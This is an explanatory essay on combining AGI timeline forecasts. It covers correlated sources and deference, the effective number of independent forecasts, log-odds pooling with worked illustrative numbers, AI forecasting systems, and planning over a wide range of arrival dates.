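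Sarma and colleagues treat the recent move towards earlier dates as a strong signal because it appears in expert surveys, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods. But they warn that forecasters and AI developers share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. The methods may be different, but many of the people using them were reacting to the same event, the release of ChatGPT. The release was real evidence, and all of them were right to take it into account, but a reader combining their forecasts should count it only once.

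Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, worried that people were treating each other's timelines as independent opinions when nearly all came from the same ten or so people. One commenter on his post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach some milestone. When he asked why, they said smart people they trusted thought so. He spoke to some of those people and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the dozen people's agreement with him had not made the claim more likely.

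In October 2022, Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two online forums popular with people worried about AI, whose AI timelines they deferred to most, second most and third most. Clarke received 91 replies. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written an influential forecast based on computing power. Each of these came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Weighting first choices more heavily than third choices hardly changed the order.

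Clarke and a colleague grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rested on similar assumptions. Deference may have been even more concentrated than this suggests, since some of the people named less often probably deferred to those named more often. Anyone could answer the survey, and respondents who like to say they think for themselves may have exaggerated how much they do.

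The survey covered one small community, whose members have since changed whom they listen to. Cotra later wrote that she deferred heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who had more hands-on experience with the latest systems. Someone who still deferred to both her and those engineers would be counting the engineers' views twice.

Clarke advises people to say where their forecasts come from. Someone who gives a "median 2040" forecast may have built a model, spent half an hour putting her own numbers into somebody else's, or copied a friend. Listeners should weigh these very differently, and they can do so only if she tells them which she did.

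### How many independent sources there are

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much overlapping forecasts are worth. Suppose n forecasts are equally accurate, each with an error of variance s², and any two of the errors have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. For m independent forecasts it would be s² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that would do the same job:

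m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore worth 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 2 sources | 5 sources | 20 sources | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If sources' errors have a correlation of 0.6, a reader gains almost nothing by going from five sources to twenty. She would do better to look for one who thinks differently, even if that person is less accurate. For example, if her first source is typically off by 10 years, averaging that source's forecasts with those of an equally accurate one whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first's reduces the typical error only to about 9.7 years. Averaging them instead with the forecasts of someone who is typically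 off by 12 years, but for unrelated reasons, reduces it to 7.8 years.

Nobody can measure r for AGI forecasts, because no one knows the errors yet. Agreement between forecasters doesn't measure it either, since two people can agree because they are both right. The reader has to guess r from what the forecasters read, whom they work with and which assumptions they share. The formula also covers only the scatter of the errors around their average. If every source is ten years too early, averaging them won't reduce that error.

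### Forecasts that change the date

Forecasting an early date can help bring it about by attracting money and researchers, as with Moore's Law. It can also alarm governments into regulating, which delays the date. Sarma and colleagues add that a pessimistic forecast may slow development by reducing investment.

Even a forecast that speeds up development can be wrong. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2040 if nobody made forecasts, and that it arrives 0.3 years sooner for each year the popular forecast falls before 2040. A forecast of 2030 would then bring AGI forward to 2037, still seven years later than predicted. The forecast would come true only if AGI arrived a full year sooner for each of those years, and nobody has measured the real effect.

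The spending that executives' forecasts attract is evidence of how much computing power there will be, but it isn't independent evidence of whether the forecasts are right.

Policy can also affect when AGI arrives, so a government that asks for the date is partly asking about its own future decisions. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how the date would change under different policies. A minister would find a forecast of a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 without new rules and 25% with them more useful than a single figure that combines both cases. Comparing two forecasters' answers in this form would also show whether they disagree about technology or about politics.

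### Pooling the forecasts

A reader who wants one number should choose a milestone and a date, then turn each source's forecast into a probability that the milestone will be reached by that date. She should then correct any bias she has good evidence for, give less weight to sources that overlap, and average the probabilities.

Suppose she chooses the LEAP survey's milestone and wants the probability that it will be reached by the end of 2035. The milestone is a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals in nearly every desk job at a reasonable cost. The figures below are illustrative but start from real forecasts.

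Company leaders expect AGI within one to four years, but they give no probability and don't share a definition. She reads this as about 90% for her milestone by 2035 and lowers it to 80%, because people who doubt AGI rarely end up running these companies. Metaculus users are forecasting a different test, so she has to convert their forecast into one for her milestone. If they give AI a 60% chance of passing the test by 2035, and she thinks her milestone has a 55% chance if AI passes and 5% if it doesn't, her estimate is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 5%, or 35%. The LEAP experts give roughly 20% by 2039, which might mean 12% by 2035. She raises this to 15%, because the institute that runs the panel thinks its experts have been underestimating recent progress.

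She leaves out the real-money markets because converting the price of a contract on an announcement into a probability for her milestone would require so many guesses that the result would mostly reflect her own judgment.

She gives the leaders a weight of 0.25, Metaculus 0.40 and LEAP 0.35. To pool the forecasts, she converts each to odds, raises them to the power of their weights and multiplies, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds:

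pooled odds = 4^0.25 × 0.538^0.40 × 0.176^0.35 = 0.60

Odds of 0.60 to 1 are a probability of about 38%.

The leaders share a single weight. If she added two more executives at 80%, gave each a weight of 0.25 and rescaled the weights to add up to 1, the answer would rise from 38% to 53%, even if the newcomers had only repeated what the first one said. She should also avoid penalising a source twice for the same fault. She has already reduced the leaders' figure to allow for selection, so she needs a different reason to give them a low weight, such as their lack of special insight into how quickly AI could take over other people's jobs.

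The weights are judgements, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Leaders (80%) | Metaculus (35%) | LEAP (15%) | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 54% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 38% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 27% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 24% |

Track records can't determine how much weight each source should get, because they cover short-term questions. Even people with similar interests choose very different weights. When Epoch AI combined other people's timelines, it gave more weight to Metaculus and the Samotsvety forecasters than the people in Clarke's survey did, and less to Cotra. A reader who reports the combined forecast of 38% should therefore add that reasonable weights could give anything from about 25% to 55%.

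The translations are uncertain too. If she had turned the Metaculus forecast into 50% instead of 35%, the pooled figure would be 44%.

An ordinary weighted average of the three probabilities would be 39%, so the choice of method makes little difference here. It matters more when forecasts are near 0% or 100%. Averaging log-odds gives great influence to anyone who claims to be nearly certain, and it doesn't work if someone says 100%, because the log-odds are then infinite. A reader may therefore want to cap extreme forecasts before averaging.

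Multiplying the sources' unweighted odds is right only if each source has separate evidence and the reader started at 50%. In that case, three sources at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, would justify 98%, whereas averaging gives 80%. If the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.5 independent sources, the combined odds would be 4 to the power of 1.5, or 8 to 1, which is 89%. Averaging is more cautious and suits forecasters who have read the same things.

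### The reader's own view

The reader can include her independent impression, meaning the probability she would give before taking other people's opinions into account. If it is 20% and she gives it a weight of 0.2, reducing the other weights in proportion, the pooled figure falls from 38% to 34%.

Clarke says that an independent impression can include other people's arguments, as long as the reader finds them convincing in themselves. But a commenter warned that this is harder than it sounds. Someone who hears "AI is ten years away" followed by technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded her when she is actually trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments. One way to check is to imagine hearing the same reasons from a stranger who concluded that AI was forty years away.

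It is useful to keep an independent impression separate from the pooled number, even if the impression is less accurate. The reader should act on the pooled number, but when someone asks what she thinks, she can contribute more by giving her own impression and saying what it is based on. If she reports only the pooled number, the next person will count Metaculus and LEAP again through her. One forecaster with short timelines explained in 2026 that he usually states probabilities closer to the view he holds before deferring, to avoid starting a cascade. Taking other people's opinions into account gives him a wider range and a somewhat later median.

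*The problem of graceful deference* suggests that copying affects people's plans as well as their forecasts. The post argues that people trying to reduce the danger from AGI put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading society not to build it, and attributes this to a "distributed correlated failure, caused by deference" to a few early thinkers. Whether that was the wrong balance is debatable, but if many people take their strategy from the same person, they will all share that person's mistakes.

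### AI forecasting systems

A reader can now also ask an AI system for a forecast. Specialised forecasting systems are usually frontier models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with software that guides them through a long research process. By the summer of 2026, these systems were close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest with about fifty questions, people took the first two places and an AI system came third.

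AI forecasts are also cheap. One blogger paid $8 for a forecast of whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, and got 7% within five minutes. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%.

Agreement between two such systems is weak confirmation, because they may run on the same underlying model and probably find many of the same web pages. If their errors had a correlation of about 0.6, as in Kota's experiment, three systems would be worth only about 1.4 independent ones.

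These models' AGI forecasts also overlap with other sources, because the models learned from text that includes executives' essays, survey reports and forum arguments about timelines. Their forecasts may be partly a summary of sources the reader has already counted. The companies whose progress she wants to predict also train the models and influence how they answer questions about AI. This report has no evidence that any developer has pushed its model towards early dates, but an outsider would find it hard to tell. The reader can at least compare models from several developers, and check whether a model's forecast changes when it can't search for other people's timelines.

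Success on fifty short-term questions is also weak evidence that a forecast for 2040 is accurate. The same blogger asked both systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres, and got probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. His own movement was putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that the question was too unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves, and admitted that it looked bad to reject their advice the first time it conflicted with his views. His reason was fair, but it applies equally to an AGI forecast that a reader likes.

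For now, an AI system is probably more useful for preparing the forecasts than for adding another one to the combination. It can suggest how likely one milestone is given another, look for contradictions among a source's forecasts, or trace a claim that appears in ten articles back to one interview. The reader can check much of this work.

### Relying on one source, or on none

Pooling takes effort, and a reader who knows which source is best can sometimes do better by using it alone. Suppose one forecaster is typically off by 5 years and two others by 10. If their errors are independent, the average of all three is also typically off by 5 years, so including the weaker forecasters does no harm. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically off by 6.2 years, which is worse than the best forecaster alone.

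But the reader may pick the wrong forecaster. In this example, choosing one forecaster gives a lower expected squared error than averaging only if she is at least 82% sure she has picked the best. Hardly anyone can be that sure about AGI, where the people who know the most also have the largest stakes, and success on short-term questions hasn't shown whom to trust on long-term ones.

Having thought about a subject the longest isn't enough reason to defer to someone. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that Yudkowsky may have thought about AI risk more than anyone and developed many of the original arguments, but it also describes dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. It argues that this record at least cancels out the case for deferring to him based on his experience. That judgement is open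 to dispute, but someone who deferred only to Yudkowsky would have had no other forecaster to compare him with.

The other alternative is not to defer at all. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, describes how its author had gone to the opposite extreme. The leading forecasters were all smarter and better informed than the author, who saw no way to choose between them and half-seriously considered assigning each one a face of a die, rolling it and planning a career around the result.

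Averaging the forecasts would be better than rolling the die, whatever the outcome. Suppose the die is equally likely to select the forecast of 80%, 35% or 15%. If the event happens, the die's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.395, while the simple average of 43% scores 0.321. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.262 and 0.188. The average does better by 0.074 in both cases, and the reader doesn't need to know which forecaster is right.

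The post rejects the die for other reasons. Someone who copies a forecast blindly can't tell how new evidence should change it. Surveys and markets also get worse if the people in them only copy each other. Finally, the author writes that "there exists no neutral deferring", because choosing an expert takes judgement about whether, for example, superforecasters' track records matter more than company leaders' inside information.

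These are good arguments for understanding the subject, but they don't show that a beginner's forecast will be more accurate than the pooled one. The post concedes that nobody seriously proposes ignoring all existing forecasts, learning machine learning from scratch and building a model of computing power. It advises deferring "mindfully", which requires studying the arguments. Studying them can help a reader choose better weights and translate between milestones more sensibly, so refusing to defer is more compatible with pooling than it seems. A reader who has no time to study would lose accuracy by trusting her first impression over everyone else's forecasts.

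### When to use a range of dates

A pooled probability is enough for a decision that depends on whether one event happens by one date, such as whether to buy a contract. Many decisions depend on *when* AGI arrives, and a single probability can be misleading for those.

Suppose a charity can run one of two projects, each of which is worthless if AGI arrives before it is finished. The quick one finishes at the end of 2030 and would do 7 units of good. The slow one finishes at the end of 2035 and would do 10. With a 38% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, the slow project is worth 6.2 units on average. If the chance by the end of 2030 is only 5%, the quick project is worth 6.65 and is the better choice. If it is 20%, the quick project is worth 5.6, and the charity should choose the slow one. The charity therefore needs a probability for 2030 as well as 2035, which it can get by pooling the same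 sources for that date.

A single central date can be even less helpful. If half the sources expect AGI around 2029 and the other half expect it around 2060 because they think present methods will stall, the average is 2044 or 2045. Neither group considers that date likely, and a plan built around it would not suit either forecast.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues for planning around a wide spread of dates. Individual forecasters already spread their probability over many years, even if their reputations suggest otherwise. The forecast from Kokotajlo, who is famous for short timelines, implies a 28% chance that AI transforms the world during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Among those with longer timelines, Forethought cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation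 of remote work is 2045.

A wide range doesn't justify doing nothing or choosing whichever date is most convenient. Ord considers a book with a one-in-five chance of coming out too late to matter. It keeps 80% of its value, so it can still be worth writing. A group can also divide its work, with some people preparing for AGI before 2030 and others starting organisations or research that will take ten years to produce results.

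Some people accept the wide range but would still put most of their effort into preparing for the early dates. They argue that fewer people are ready for them, that an early AGI would be more dangerous, and that work done for 2029 will mostly still be useful in 2040, while a ten-year project is no help if AGI arrives in three years. This is a disagreement about where effort does the most good, and two people can have it even if they assign the same probability to each arrival date.

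*Enough about AI timelines* adds that if someone changes her strategy every time a new model comes out, the strategy probably wasn't robust enough. That is sound advice for plans that can work across many dates. But some decisions depend on timing, such as whether to lobby the present US administration or wait for the next, and a narrower forecast would be valuable for these.

Planners can also decide in advance what would make them change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering longer timelines if AI systems can complete multi-week software projects without help, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index doesn't exactly match the second condition, because it counts tasks that Claude leads while people supervise. Before a developer announces that it has passed 50%, planners who adopt that condition should write down which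 measure counts and who will check it.
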